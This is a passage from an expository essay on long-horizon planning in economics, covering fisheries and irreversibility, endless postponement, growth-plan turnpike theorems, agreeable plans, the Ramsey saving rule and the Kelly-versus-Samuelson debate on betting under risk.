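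Khan and Stinchcombe apply the distinction between reversible and irreversible choices to fisheries. They prove that if a planner can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, the best long-run average is the same from every starting point. Suppose e tonnes of fish left in the water grow to e + 0.4e(1 − e/100) tonnes by the next year. Leaving 50 tonnes each year gives the highest sustainable catch, 10 tonnes, which economists call the *golden rule* level. If overfishing has cut the stock to 5 tonnes, nine years without fishing bring it back to about 58. The manager can then take 8 tonnes in the tenth year and 10 tonnes every year after that. The long-run average catch is therefore 10 tonnes a year, the same as for a healthy fishery, so a patient manager values the two equally.

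Extinction is different because no later policy can reverse it. In a version of the model with errors in counting and harvesting, Khan and Stinchcombe value a policy at q × u, where u is the yearly benefit while the fish survive and q is the probability that they survive forever. A catch of 8 tonnes with a 90 percent chance of permanent survival is worth 7.2, and a catch of 10 tonnes with a 50 percent chance is worth 5. If extinction is certain under every policy, all policies are worth zero, whether they keep the fish alive for ten years or a million. A related problem arises when an action changes how long society will last. Averaging over the length of the future hides the benefit to the people who live in the extra years, so Khan and Stinchcombe propose comparing totals in such cases.

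The calculation also assumes that having no fish is the worst outcome. For someone trying to rid a lake of an invasive species, extinction is a permanent success. Patience makes the choice more important both to this person and to someone who wants to keep the fish, but which option is better depends on what each of them wants.

### Endless postponement

Suppose a fund grows by 5 percent a year and its owner has *linear utility*, meaning that each extra unit spent adds the same benefit. With a yearly discount factor of γ, spending a fund that starts at 1 after t years is worth (1.05γ)ᵗ. Spending at once is best if γ is below 1/1.05, about 0.952, but above that every extra year of waiting raises the value. At γ = 0.96, waiting 100 years is worth about 2.2 and waiting 1,000 years about 2,900. The owner can improve any plan that spends money by delaying the spending another year, and a plan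 that never spends is worth nothing. So there is no best plan, even though the owner discounts the future by 4 percent a year. Blackwell's existence theorem doesn't apply, because a fund that can grow forever has infinitely many possible states.

The same thing can happen when rewards have a ceiling. The agent described earlier could collect a single reward, which rose from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. An exponential discounter waits 30 steps at γ = 0.999 and 315 steps at γ = 0.99999. As *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, an agent that maximises its total over a fixed lifetime waits until the last moment, so an agent with an infinite lifetime waits forever and gets nothing.

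Economists often study a similar difficulty with a cake that neither grows nor spoils. *A Deterministic and Linear Model of Dynamic Optimization* (Lahiri, 2025) describes the basic problem, in which the owner decides at each date how much to eat and how much to leave for later. Suppose the cake has size 1 and eating an amount c in a year brings a benefit of √c, so each extra bite that year adds less than the one before. The best plan for T years is to eat 1/T each year, for a total benefit of √T. Over 100 years, the owner eats 1 percent a year for a total benefit of 10, and over 10,000 years, 0.01 percent a year for a total of 100. As T grows, the amount eaten in any given year shrinks towards zero, so the limit of these plans is to eat nothing, which brings no benefit.

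With an infinite future, no plan is best. If a plan gave two years different amounts of cake, moving a little from the larger slice to the smaller would permanently raise the total. A best plan would therefore have to give every year the same amount. But the only way to divide one cake equally among infinitely many years is to eat nothing in any of them, which is the worst plan.

This is why the limit of best plans can be a bad plan, one that includes their sacrifices but none of their benefit. To take the limit, we fix a year and see what the plans prescribe for it as the horizon grows. In the fund and the single-reward example, the benefit moves later until it lies beyond any fixed year. In the cake example, the benefit is spread over more and more years, so each year's share shrinks to zero.

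A good plan may exist even when this limit is bad. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that must work for √l consecutive days to earn l days of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If it followed the limit of these plans, it would work forever. It could instead work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on, and the share of its days spent on holiday would approach 100 percent. Khan and Stinchcombe discuss a case where no such plan exists. An agent waits for n periods, collects 1 per period for another n, and then gets nothing. Over any long, fixed lifetime it can achieve an average of about 1/2, but every plan for an infinite future has an average of zero.

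Never eating the cake can also be the right choice. In Lahiri's version, the objective puts a weight on the cake remaining at each date, and never eating is optimal if having more cake left is never worse. An owner who values eating the cake but keeps postponing it could behave just like one who values having it, even though never eating is the worst plan for the first owner and the best for the second.

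The economist Tjalling Koopmans found endless postponement in a model of national growth and called it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how it arises when a planner counts everyone's welfare equally and the population grows exponentially. Saving now allows a future generation to run down the country's capital in a burst of consumption, and a later generation will have more people to enjoy it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, waiting 70 years doubles the number of people who benefit. Waiting longer is therefore always better, and in the limit society saves everything. Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, reports that economists use this paradox to argue for discounting.

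But equal weighting doesn't always lead to endless postponement. In Koopmans's model in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a best path exists with a discount rate of zero if each generation counts equally regardless of its size. To compare paths, Koopmans adapted Frank Ramsey's 1928 method of adding up each period's shortfall from a target level instead of the benefits themselves, and used the golden rule as the target. In the fishery example, the recovery plan falls short of 10 tonnes by a total of about 92 tonnes, whereas a plan that catches 1 tonne a year forever has an infinite shortfall. The best path in the model approaches the golden rule because extra capital brings diminishing returns, so saving more eventually stops being worthwhile.

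A ceiling on capital can also end the postponement. In the model of *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025), very patient planners invest until they reach the ceiling in finite time, then consume a steady amount forever. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta give two fairly general conditions under which the limit of the best finite plans is a best plan for the infinite future.

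These results bear on Cannell's claim because taking control of the universe is a form of investment. If more control always allows further expansion on better terms, agents with different goals could agree at every date to keep expanding. But if they always did so, none of them would ever get what it wanted, so their shared plan would not be best for any of them. If expansion eventually slows or hits a limit, they have a reason to stop and use what they have gained, and an apple-lover and a banana-lover would use it differently. Their early agreement still helps predict their first steps, provided that expansion doesn't destroy anything one of them needs later.

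### Research before an irreversible choice

Khan and Stinchcombe also ask how long a patient society should study an innovation before adopting it. Suppose adoption is permanent and will change the yearly benefit by +1 with probability 0.6 or by −1 with probability 0.4. Adopting at once has an expected gain of 0.2 a year. If research can eventually reveal which effect the innovation will have, society can wait for the result and adopt only a beneficial innovation, which raises the expected gain to 0.6 a year. A patient society would do the research even if it took 500 years and cost something every year, because a finite period of costs doesn't affect the long-run average.

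Research matters less when the decision can be reversed. If society can undo a harmful innovation at a permanent loss of 0.1 a year, adopting without research has an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56. As that loss approaches zero, any innovation with some chance of being beneficial becomes worth trying.

Khan and Stinchcombe connect this to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules for acting when harm may be serious or irreversible. The strictest version forbids any action that isn't certain to be harmless, which would rule out almost everything. They interpret the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration as requiring enough research to be reasonably certain that either the harm or the cost of reversing it is not too great.

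Research can start before anyone has settled on a final goal. An innovation that doubles the apple harvest and halves the banana harvest helps people who want apples and hurts people who want bananas, but both groups benefit from learning what it does before deciding whether to adopt it. That decision requires choosing between their goals. Research can also become another form of endless postponement, because if every additional year removes a little more doubt, stopping a year later is always slightly better, and a patient society would never adopt anything.

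Patience also doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Khan and Stinchcombe (2018), in *Planning for the long run*, consider problems in which early events determine which futures remain possible. In these problems, the risks a society should take depend on the curvature of its welfare function, which describes how much less an extra benefit counts when people are already well off.

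## Growth plans whose first steps do not depend on the final target

A national growth plan sets how much a country consumes and invests each year. A plan that ends after 20 years also needs a *target stock*, the amount of capital the country must still have at the end. Without one, the best plan runs down every factory by the last day, because leftover capital adds nothing to the total. A target prevents this, but someone has to choose how large it should be.

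Any target for the capital left at the end of a plan is hard to defend. Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, points out that this capital has value only because of what people can do with it afterwards. To value it correctly, the planner would have to solve the problem for the following years too, and so on without end. The economist Roy Harrod stopped the regress by supposing that an atomic explosion would end the world at some distant date, after which nobody would need capital.

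Other economists used an infinite horizon, which needs neither an end date nor a target. A speaker in the discussion of Koopmans's growth model, printed in *Semaine d'etude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, argued that they had done so mainly for convenience. Since infinite horizons had caused problems too, the speaker would rather give them up than an ethical principle such as equal weighting.

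Chakravarty came to favour finite plans with a target for practical work, since nobody knows the technology or preferences of the distant future. This raised the question of how much the target affects what a country should do this year. Dutta recounts the first attempts to answer it. In 1962 Chakravarty calculated the best plans for a simple economy in which output is proportional to capital, and found that consumption in the early years depended more on the length of the plan than on the target. But in 1966 Maneschi used other parameter values in the same model and found that early consumption could depend on the target.

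Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose that capital grows by 5 percent a year unless people consume it, and that consuming an amount c brings a benefit of √c. To leave a stock of a after T years, the country has to set aside a/1.05ᵀ today. It can then plan with the rest as if there were no target, so the target lowers consumption by the same proportion in every year. If the target is twice the initial capital, the reduction is 75 percent for a 20-year plan and 17 percent for a 50-year plan. With 10 percent growth, the figures are 30 percent and 1.7 percent. Even without a target, first-year consumption depends on the length of the plan. At 5 percent growth, it should be 3 percent of capital for a 20-year plan, but only 0.5 percent for a 50-year plan.

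The target loses its influence here only if it stays fixed while the plan gets longer. A planner might instead aim for half of the largest stock the country could accumulate by the end date. That target halves consumption in every year, whether the plan lasts 20 years or 200.

### The turnpike

Chakravarty's model has a single good, but economists had already considered targets that specify a mix of goods. In 1937 John von Neumann described an economy in which goods are used up to make other goods, and showed that it can grow fastest at a particular mix, with every stock increasing at the same rate. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow used this result in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), where they supposed that a planner wants as much as possible of some other mix, perhaps mostly steel or mostly grain, by a set date.

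They compared von Neumann's mix to a turnpike, an American toll highway. A driver travelling between two distant towns does best to take the highway for most of the journey, even if neither town is on it. Similarly, a long growth plan moves to the fastest-growing mix, stays close to it, and turns towards the target mix near the end.

Roy Radner's 1961 proof explains why. Suppose the economy grows by 5 percent a year on the turnpike and by at most 4 percent a year with any noticeably different mix. Suppose also that a plan that joins the turnpike at once and leaves it at the end finishes with at least half the stock that uninterrupted 5 percent growth would give. The best plan must then finish with at least half too. Each year off the turnpike multiplies the final stock by at most 1.04/1.05, and 73 such years would more than halve it. So the best plan spends at most 72 years off the turnpike,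 however long the plan lasts.

Two planners with different target mixes will therefore follow nearly the same path for most of a long plan. The argument doesn't show that their first steps agree, because it limits how many years they spend off the turnpike but not when those years occur.

Technology and tastes may also change too much for any fixed mix to remain the fastest-growing one. In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved turnpike theorems for economies that change over time, without assuming that a best path of steady growth exists. The proofs rely on *reachable* stocks, roughly those the economy can build from its present position in a limited time. If the economy can always move to a better path at a limited loss, staying on the worse path and losing a little every year can't be best.

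Jinkichi Tsukui worked out a turnpike for Japan from data on what its industries bought from one another, and the Japanese government used the resulting model in its planning.

### Why a target for one good stops mattering

William Brock proved in 1971 that a plan's first steps can be almost independent of its end, and Tapan Mitra extended the result in 1983. Their theorem, as Dutta sets it out, concerns an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or invest. Investing nothing produces nothing, and there are no increasing returns to scale. People always prefer more consumption to less, but each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. Technology and preferences may change from year to year.

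Discounting is not among the assumptions. The theorem allows it, but also holds when every year counts equally and the tail bound is infinite.

The first step of the argument is that a higher target never lowers investment. An extra unit of capital in year 5 is worth more to a country with a higher target, because meeting that target requires a larger sacrifice and the extra unit relieves more of it. To provide that unit, people must give up the same consumption in year 5 whatever the target is. So the country with the higher target invests at least as much in year 5, and the same reasoning applies to every other year.

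The same is true of a longer horizon. A 21-year plan with no target still needs some capital at the end of year 20 to produce anything in year 21. Its first 20 years are therefore the best 20-year plan for reaching that amount of capital, and by the first step of the argument they involve at least as much investment in every year as a 20-year plan with no target.

As the horizon grows, investment in the first year rises or stays the same, but it can't exceed what the country has. It must therefore approach a limit, so once the horizon is long enough, adding more years hardly changes it. The same is true of investment in any other fixed year.

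Early investment under a plan with a target can now be bounded using two plans without one. Suppose a 20-year plan must leave 5 units of capital, and a 40-year plan without a target would hold 6 units at the end of year 20. In its early years, the plan with the target invests at least as much as a 20-year plan without one, and at most as much as the 40-year plan. As all the horizons lengthen, early investment under the two plans without targets approaches the same level, so investment under the plan with the target approaches it too. This works for any target that long plans without a target would exceed anyway. The theorem guarantees the result for targets up to some positive bound, but doesn't cover targets above it.

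For example, suppose a village grows one crop. Planting x units of seed gives a harvest of √x units the next season, and eating c units brings a benefit of ln c. All seasons count equally, and the village starts with a harvest of half a unit. If s is the share of the harvest it plants in one season and s′ the share it plants in the next, the best plan satisfies

s = 0.5/(1.5 − s′).

A village with no target should plant nothing in the last season, 1/3 of its harvest in the season before, 3/7 in the one before that, then 7/15, and so on back towards 1/2. Another village has to finish with two thirds of a unit of seed. This is a high target, since even a village that ate nothing could never sustain more than 1 unit. If three more seasons follow the first, the village with no target should plant 47 percent of its first harvest and the village with the target should plant 67 percent. With five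 more seasons the figures are 49 and 55 percent, and with ten they are 50.0 and 50.2 percent.

The gap shrinks because planting 1 percent more seed raises the next harvest by only about half a percent, so little of an early effort lasts to the end of the plan. A village with a high target does better to save normally for most of the plan and build up its stock in the last few seasons. In this example, long plans without a target keep about a quarter of a unit of seed. The squeeze covers only targets below that amount, but the example shows that higher targets can lose their influence too.

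Of the three meanings of independence, this is low regret rather than unanimity. The two villages never have the same best action, but each would lose very little by taking the other's first step. Their discount factor still affects that step, however long the plan is. If it were 0.9 per season instead of 1, the best share to plant at the start of a long plan would fall from 50 percent to 45 percent. So the villagers can choose the target later, but they have to decide now how to weigh this season's meals against next season's.

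In the cake example, the best finite plans approach a bad infinite plan. Brock and Mitra showed that in models with one good, if the infinite problem has a best plan under the catching-up criterion, the best finite plans approach it.

The result also holds under some increasing returns. In 1984 Mitra and Debraj Ray showed that without the assumption about returns to scale, there may be several best plans for a given horizon, but one can be chosen for each horizon so that the first steps still converge as the horizon grows. Dutta expects even this to fail if extra consumption can also bring increasing benefits.

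### How fast the target loses its influence

The theorem shows that a long enough horizon exists but does not give its length. Dutta remarks that the result would have very little practical use if the choices for the first three periods settled only when the plan covered three million periods. At the time of his survey there was no general estimate of the required length, and he thought it would probably depend heavily on the model.

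Estimates are easier to find for an economy that stays near its long-run level of capital. Boston University's *Study Problems for Macroeconomics* gives an example in which the gap between actual and long-run capital is the sum of two terms. One shrinks by 5 percent a year, and the other grows by about 7.4 percent a year. The growing term brings capital to its target in the last year. Because it grows throughout the plan, it must be tiny at the start.

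With these figures, raising the target by 1 unit raises the capital carried into the second year by about 0.08 units in a 10-year plan, 0.003 in a 50-year plan and 0.0001 in a 100-year plan. The example discounts at about 2 percent a year, but discounting accounts for less than half of this decline. With no discounting and the same 5 percent rate of shrinkage, the 50-year figure would be about 0.0075.

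Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as engines and chemical plants, has a name for this pattern. A problem has an *exponential turnpike* if, at time t in a plan of length T, the best path is within

C(e^(−μt) + e^(−μ(T−t)))

of the turnpike, for some positive constants C and μ. The first term is the influence of the starting point, which fades as time passes. The second is the influence of the end, which is negligible at the start of a long plan. But μ differs from one system to another, and a slow system may need a very long plan.

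Mirrlees and Stern (1972), in *Fairly Good Plans*, asked how much people lose if the planner uses too short a horizon. In one of their examples, technical progress raises productivity by 3 percent a year, the country starts with capital worth three years' output, and there is no discounting. An extra unit of consumption counts four times as much for a generation half as rich. The planner aims to reach the best path of steady growth by the end of the plan.

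If the country saved all its output, it could reach that path in less than 13 years, but it would consume nothing until then. If it saves half its output, it gets there in 33 years, and the loss compared with the best infinite plan is equivalent to giving up about 5.5 percent of consumption forever. Saving 40 percent takes 47 years and reduces the loss to 1.3 percent, while saving 35 percent takes 62 years and reduces it to 0.3 percent. A planner who wants to come within 1 percent of the best result therefore needs a horizon of about 50 years or more. Mirrlees and Stern conclude that planners should not use short horizons without a special justification.

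The first step doesn't have to be exact, but it can't be arbitrary either. In the same example, the best plan starts by saving 37 percent of output and gradually reduces this to 25 percent. A country that always saved 32 percent would lose only about 0.3 percent, while one that followed the golden rule policy and always saved 50 percent would lose about 8 percent.

A better treatment of the final year might allow a shorter horizon. Requiring the country to reach the steady path by a fixed date makes it save too much. Mirrlees and Stern suggest that a planner could instead value the capital left at the end at the prices that would hold on the steady path, but this makes the country save too little. They expect a compromise between the two to do much better than either. Their calculation also assumes that the country follows one plan forever. Real planners would replace it every few years,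 which might make even a short horizon good enough, but Mirrlees and Stern found no easy way to calculate how much this would help.

### When the end of the plan decides which good to store

Dutta uses an example of the following form to show that the one-good theorem doesn't extend to two goods. A country starts with half a unit each of rice and wheat. In the first year it can convert either into the other without loss. After that it can store both but can't convert them. People value only rice in odd-numbered years and only wheat in even-numbered years, and a unit is worth more the later they eat it.

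If the plan ends in year 11, the country should convert everything into rice in the first year and eat it all in year 11. If the plan ends in year 12, the country should convert everything into wheat in the first year instead. Adding a year always reverses the best first step, however long the plan is.

The loss from choosing the wrong good may still be small. A country that stores wheat for a plan ending in year 11 can eat it in year 10, when a unit is worth less. If the value of a unit rises by 1 percent a year, the loss is about 1 percent of the total. If the value doubles every year, the loss is half. The best action is equally sensitive to the horizon in both cases, but the regret is low only in the first.

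Brock's argument does not apply here because it requires targets to be ordered. With one good, a higher target can only increase the investment required, but with two, a country that needs more rice at the end should store more rice and less wheat, which is in no sense more investment than before.

Lengthening the plan doesn't always reveal the best infinite plan either. In another of Dutta's examples, a country has to choose in the first year between two assets. The first provides 1 unit of food every year forever. The second is like a herd that people can only eat all at once. It provides nothing until they eat it, and if they do so in year t, they get slightly more than t units, say t + 1. Over 100 years, the first asset provides 100 units and the herd provides 101. The herd also provides one more unit over every other finite horizon, so the best finite plan is always to choose the herd.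 But with an infinite future, the first asset is better, because whenever people eat the herd, the total from the first asset later exceeds what the herd provided.

Having many goods doesn't always make the first step depend on the end of the plan. David Gale showed in 1967 that in an economy with many goods, the first steps converge as plans get longer, provided that technology and preferences stay the same and the usual assumptions about diminishing returns hold. The original turnpike theorem also allowed planners to want different goods. A planner who wants steel and one who wants grain can share most of their path because both need the same mix of goods to grow, and each can convert that mix towards its final target later. In the rice and wheat example, however, the country can convert its stock only in the first year, so it has to choose before it can benefit from waiting.

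Another way to restore agreement is to limit how much the distant future can matter. Maćkowiak (2003), in *Sensitivity of optimal paths with respect to horizon length*, proves that the first steps of long plans agree in an economy with many goods, even with increasing returns, if the infinite-horizon problem has only one best plan. The target must be a stock that the economy can reach and then maintain. The theorem also assumes that two streams of consumption have almost the same value if they agree for long enough, whatever happens afterwards. Maćkowiak's application uses discounting, which normally ensures this. The rice and wheat example violates the assumption because a unit eaten in the distant future is worth more than a unit eaten now.

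### When the average settles but the actions don't

Dutta also proved a result about the value of plans rather than the actions in them. If the economy can always produce more than it started with, up to some ceiling, and technology and preferences eventually stabilize, the average yearly benefit of the best plan approaches the same figure as the horizon lengthens, for all starting stocks above zero. The result allows for many goods and increasing returns.

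Dutta concludes that a planner who doesn't know the end date can start now and adjust the plan as they learn more, with almost no loss in the long-run average. This is weaker than it sounds, because even ten years of famine would not change that average. The theorem also doesn't cover the rice and wheat example, because what people value there keeps alternating. Dutta gives a separate example in which preferences never settle and the average depends on the horizon.

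### Choosing only the opening

A planner doesn't need to fix the whole plan today. In *Agreeable Plans* (1973), Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees considered a planner who chooses only an opening segment, which Hammond calls an *overture*, and settles the rest after learning the horizon.

Let V be the best total a country can obtain over T years, and let V(N) be the best total it can obtain if it must follow a proposed plan for the first N years and can choose freely after that. The plan is *agreeable* if, for every N, the loss V − V(N) approaches zero as T grows. This definition applies the idea of low regret to uncertainty about the horizon.

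According to the abstracts of his later papers, listed in the University of Warwick's *Growth and Exhaustible Resources*, Hammond showed in 1975 that with many capital goods, the path that finite plans approach as their horizons grow is agreeable in many cases. If both production and welfare have diminishing returns, no other plan can be agreeable. In 1979 Hammond and John Kennan defined *uniformly optimal* plans, which over every long enough horizon are at most slightly worse than any alternative. They showed that these plans are agreeable in a strong sense, and that in most cases where an optimal plan is known to exist, it is uniformly optimal.

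Dutta found the concept interesting but the literature "largely inconclusive", because it had shown that agreeable plans exist, and how they relate to optimal ones, only in very special cases. He cites the papers of 1973 and 1975 but not the one with Kennan, which partly answers his complaint about the relation to optimal plans. That paper leaves open what to do when no optimal plan exists, which is common under equal weighting.

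The herd example also shows that an agreeable opening is safe only for a planner who will eventually find out when to stop. Keeping the herd for the first N years is agreeable because the country loses nothing at any longer horizon, as long as it learns the end date in time to eat the herd. But if the end date never arrives, the country keeps the herd forever and eats nothing. The other asset is the best choice for an infinite future, but it isn't agreeable, because a country that chooses it loses 1 unit at every finite horizon.

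Planners can apply the same test to an unknown target instead of an unknown horizon. Suppose the village doesn't know whether it will have to finish with no seed or with two thirds of a unit. With ten seasons left after the first, it can plant half its harvest now and lose almost nothing in either case. Now suppose the country with rice and wheat is storing food for a single feast at the end, where people will eat only one of the two, and nobody yet knows which. If it converts everything into the wrong good, it loses the whole feast. If it keeps half a unit of each, it loses half the feast whichever good people want, and a longer plan does not reduce that loss. The country therefore needs to know the target before its only chance to convert passes, while the village can wait to find out.

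## Risk and diminishing returns: what stays relevant at long horizons

Rice and wheat caused trouble because the country couldn't convert one into the other after learning which it needed. Money avoids this problem because its owner can decide at the end whether to spend it on apples or bananas. Suppose money serves every goal in the class equally well, and a trustee manages a fund for a beneficiary whose goal nobody has named. The trustee still has to decide how much to spend this year and how much risk to take. Both decisions depend on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to the beneficiary as the beneficiary has more of it.

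Economists measure how quickly returns diminish with a number, η (eta). When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra unit falls by about η percent. Doubling consumption therefore halves the value of an extra unit at η = 1, cuts it to a quarter at η = 2 and to a sixteenth at η = 4. At η = 0 every unit is worth the same, which is roughly true for a charity that buys vaccines at a fixed price and could never run out of children to vaccinate. A household that buys food first and luxuries last has a higher η. If η is constant, the benefit of consuming an amount c is ln c when η = 1 and c^(1−η)/(1−η) otherwise.

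### How much to spend each year

Suppose the fund earns a safe 5 percent a year, must last forever, and counts all years equally. A unit saved today becomes 1.05 units next year. On the best path the trustee can't gain by moving a unit from one year to the next, so an extra unit today must be worth 1.05 times as much as an extra unit next year. For its value to fall by 5 percent a year, consumption has to grow by 5/η percent a year. This is the Ramsey rule, from Ramsey's 1928 work on saving. In general it reads

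g = (r − δ)/η,

where g is the growth rate of consumption, r is the return and δ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts welfare, here zero.

If the fund spends a fixed share m of its wealth each year, wealth grows at the rate r − m, and consumption grows with it. Setting r − m equal to r/η gives

m = r(η − 1)/η.

The trustee should spend 2.5 percent of the fund each year if η = 2, and 3.75 percent if η = 4. The rate rises with η because later consumers will be richer than present ones, and a higher η means extra money does less for richer people. At η = 1 the formula gives a spending rate of zero, which is the endless postponement described earlier, so no best plan exists.

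If the fund has to last only 50 years and can end empty, the trustee should spend 3.5 percent in the first year at η = 2 and 4.4 percent at η = 4. Over 200 years, the gap between the two rates is slightly wider, and both are almost the same as for an infinite future.

Using the wrong η also causes large losses. If a beneficiary has η = 2 and the trustee always spends 3.75 percent, the loss is equivalent to losing a quarter of the fund at the start. In the opposite case, with η = 4 and a trustee who always spends 2.5 percent, it is equivalent to losing 16 percent. Discounting welfare by 1 percent a year ends the postponement at η = 1, where the best rate becomes 1 percent, but the best rates for η = 2 and η = 4 still differ, at 3 and 4 percent.

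### Betting on a biased coin

The same number governs choices about risk, where economists call it *relative risk aversion*. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 flips. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. They knew the coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and they could stake any part of their money on each flip at even odds. The game had a maximum payout, which we can ignore for now.

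A bettor who stakes a fraction f of the money on heads multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. At the best stake, a slightly larger bet would add as much value in the wins as it removes in the losses, so

0.6(1 + f)^(−η) = 0.4(1 − f)^(−η).

The solution is 20 percent for η = 1, about 10 percent for η = 2 and about 5 percent for η = 4. The 20 percent stake is the *Kelly fraction*, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who showed in 1956 that it gives the fastest long-run growth. A bettor with η = 0 stakes everything every time, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. After 300 flips this bettor's expected winnings are about 14 trillion trillion dollars, but the chance of having any money left is less than 1 in 10^66.

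The number of flips doesn't change the fraction of their money a bettor should stake on each one. On the last flip, a bettor with η = 2 should stake about 10 percent of whatever is left, whether $5 or $5,000. The prospect of that bet makes money more valuable by the same proportion at every level of wealth, so the same fraction is right for the second-to-last flip, and so on back to the first. Discounting doesn't change the fraction either, because the payout comes on a single date and a discount would shrink every outcome equally. Haghani and Dewey make the same point about the stock market. If returns are independent from year to year and η is constant, the horizon affects how much an investor values the opportunity to invest but not how much they should put at risk.

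If anything, a longer game makes the wrong stake more costly. After 300 flips, the Kelly stake gives an average outcome of about $3.2 million and a median of $10,504, while a 10 percent stake gives a median of only about $2,280. Yet a bettor with η = 2, who judges an outcome W by −1/W, would value 300 flips with the Kelly stake at exactly $25, the same as not playing. This is because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the average of 1/W stays the same from flip to flip. The same bettor would value 300 flips with the 10 percent stake as highly as receiving about $525 for certain, and that figure doubles with every 68 further flips.

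Agents that want as much as possible of the same resource can therefore take different first steps, however patient they are. This is a problem for Cannell's claim even if we ignore what the agents want the resource for.

### Samuelson's objection to the growth-optimal rule

As the game gets longer, the probability that a Kelly bettor ends up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction approaches 1. This is because each flip multiplies a bettor's money, which adds a term to its logarithm, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Against a bettor who stakes 10 percent, the probability is about 81 percent after 300 flips and 99.7 percent after 3,000. According to Ross (1999), this result led some writers to suggest that any other choice would be irrational.

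The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). He accepted that the growth-optimal investor is virtually certain to finish ahead. But it doesn't follow that this investor has the highest expected utility, or comes close to it as the game gets longer. Samuelson concluded that for every constant η other than 1, the rule is suboptimal at every horizon and "never a good approximation".

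The disagreement comes from the rare games that go badly. If only half of 300 flips come up heads, the Kelly stake turns $25 into about 5 cents, while the 10 percent stake leaves $5.54. Fewer than one game in 3,000 goes that badly, but at η = 2 a dollar matters about 10,000 times as much to someone with 5 cents as to someone with $5. In longer games such failures are rarer, but the possible losses are more severe.

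Samuelson had made a similar point about a colleague who refused a single favourable bet but said he would gladly take 100 of them. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts his reply that taking 100 bets makes an overall loss very unlikely but makes the largest possible loss much bigger. In *Risk and Uncertainty* he warned that virtual certainty is not complete certainty. Ross later showed that accepting a long series of good bets is often consistent with maximising expected utility, so the colleague need not have been irrational. Ross's result concerns whether to bet, and people who agree to bet can still disagree about how much to stake.

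Samuelson kept up the argument for decades. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that the log investor would almost surely beat him in a long game, but he preferred to follow his own taste for risk. *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (Whitmeyer, 2026) cites the essay as a classic warning.

In letters to William Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors choosing between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Harriet (η = 2) should put 2/9 of her money in the stock, Dick (η = 1) should put in half, and Tom (η = 1/2) should put in all of it. If Dick persuades Harriet to copy him, she does as badly as if she threw away a tenth of her money each period and invested the rest her own way. Samuelson said that repeating the investment over many periods would not remove this harm.

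In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) concedes the theoretical point that the Kelly rule does not maximise every utility function, but replies that nobody claimed it did. He illustrates the danger with a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average, in which the worst of 1,000 Kelly bettors turned $1,000 into $18. But 166 of the Kelly bettors finished with more than 100 times their starting money, compared with only one bettor staking half the Kelly fraction. Half Kelly reduced the chance of losing more than half the money from about 8 percent to 1 percent. Ziemba advises staking a smaller fraction of the Kelly bet when the risk is too great. Choosing that fraction still amounts to choosing η, since half Kelly is roughly the best strategy for η = 2.

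Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, offers a stronger defence. He points out that Samuelson holds the utility of final wealth fixed as the game gets longer. If investors instead care about their growth rate, the Kelly rule becomes optimal in the long run. The growth rate settles at about 2 percent per flip with the Kelly stake and 1.5 percent with a 10 percent stake, so everyone who prefers faster growth should choose Kelly, however their utility rises with the growth rate.

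This restores unanimity by changing the class of goals. Like other long-run averages, the growth rate is unaffected by any fixed loss. A bettor who gave away 99 percent of the $25 before the first flip would have the same long-run growth rate as one who kept it all. Investors who plan to spend the money at the end have reason to care about the loss.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) goes further than Markowitz. It is part of ergodicity economics, a programme that derives the utility function from how wealth changes over time. The growth-maximising function is logarithmic when gains and losses multiply wealth, as in the coin game, and linear when they add to it. If this were the right way to choose the function, η would follow from the game and nobody would have to name it. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by a mathematical economist, interprets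 the programme as a prescription to maximise growth and rejects it. The programme's derivation identifies the strategy that makes wealth grow fastest, but it doesn't show that people who accept slower growth to avoid ruin have misunderstood their own goals.

### What a distant investor can leave unnamed

Other features of the goal do stop mattering as the horizon grows. Suppose two investors have $100 each and will spend everything on a single future date. Both have η = 2 for the money they can spend freely, but one must first repay a debt of $50 on that date. If safe bonds pay 3 percent a year, the debtor can buy enough bonds to cover the debt and invest the rest just as the other investor would. The bonds cost $37 if the date is 10 years away, $21 if it is 30 and $2.60 if it is 100. If the investor without a debt puts half of the $100 in shares, the debtor should put in 31 percent at 10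 years, 40 percent at 30 and 49 percent at 100. The debt loses its influence as the horizon grows, just as a fixed target does in a long growth plan.

If the bonds paid no interest, then at every horizon the debtor would need $50 to cover the debt and would put only 25 percent in shares. The result depends on wealth growing as well as on a long horizon.

Economists call theorems of this kind *portfolio turnpikes*, by analogy with the turnpikes of growth theory. Jan Mossin proved the first in 1968 for a family of utility functions that includes the debtor's. Hayne Leland extended it to a larger family in 1972 and named the property, and Nils Hakansson generalised it further in 1974.

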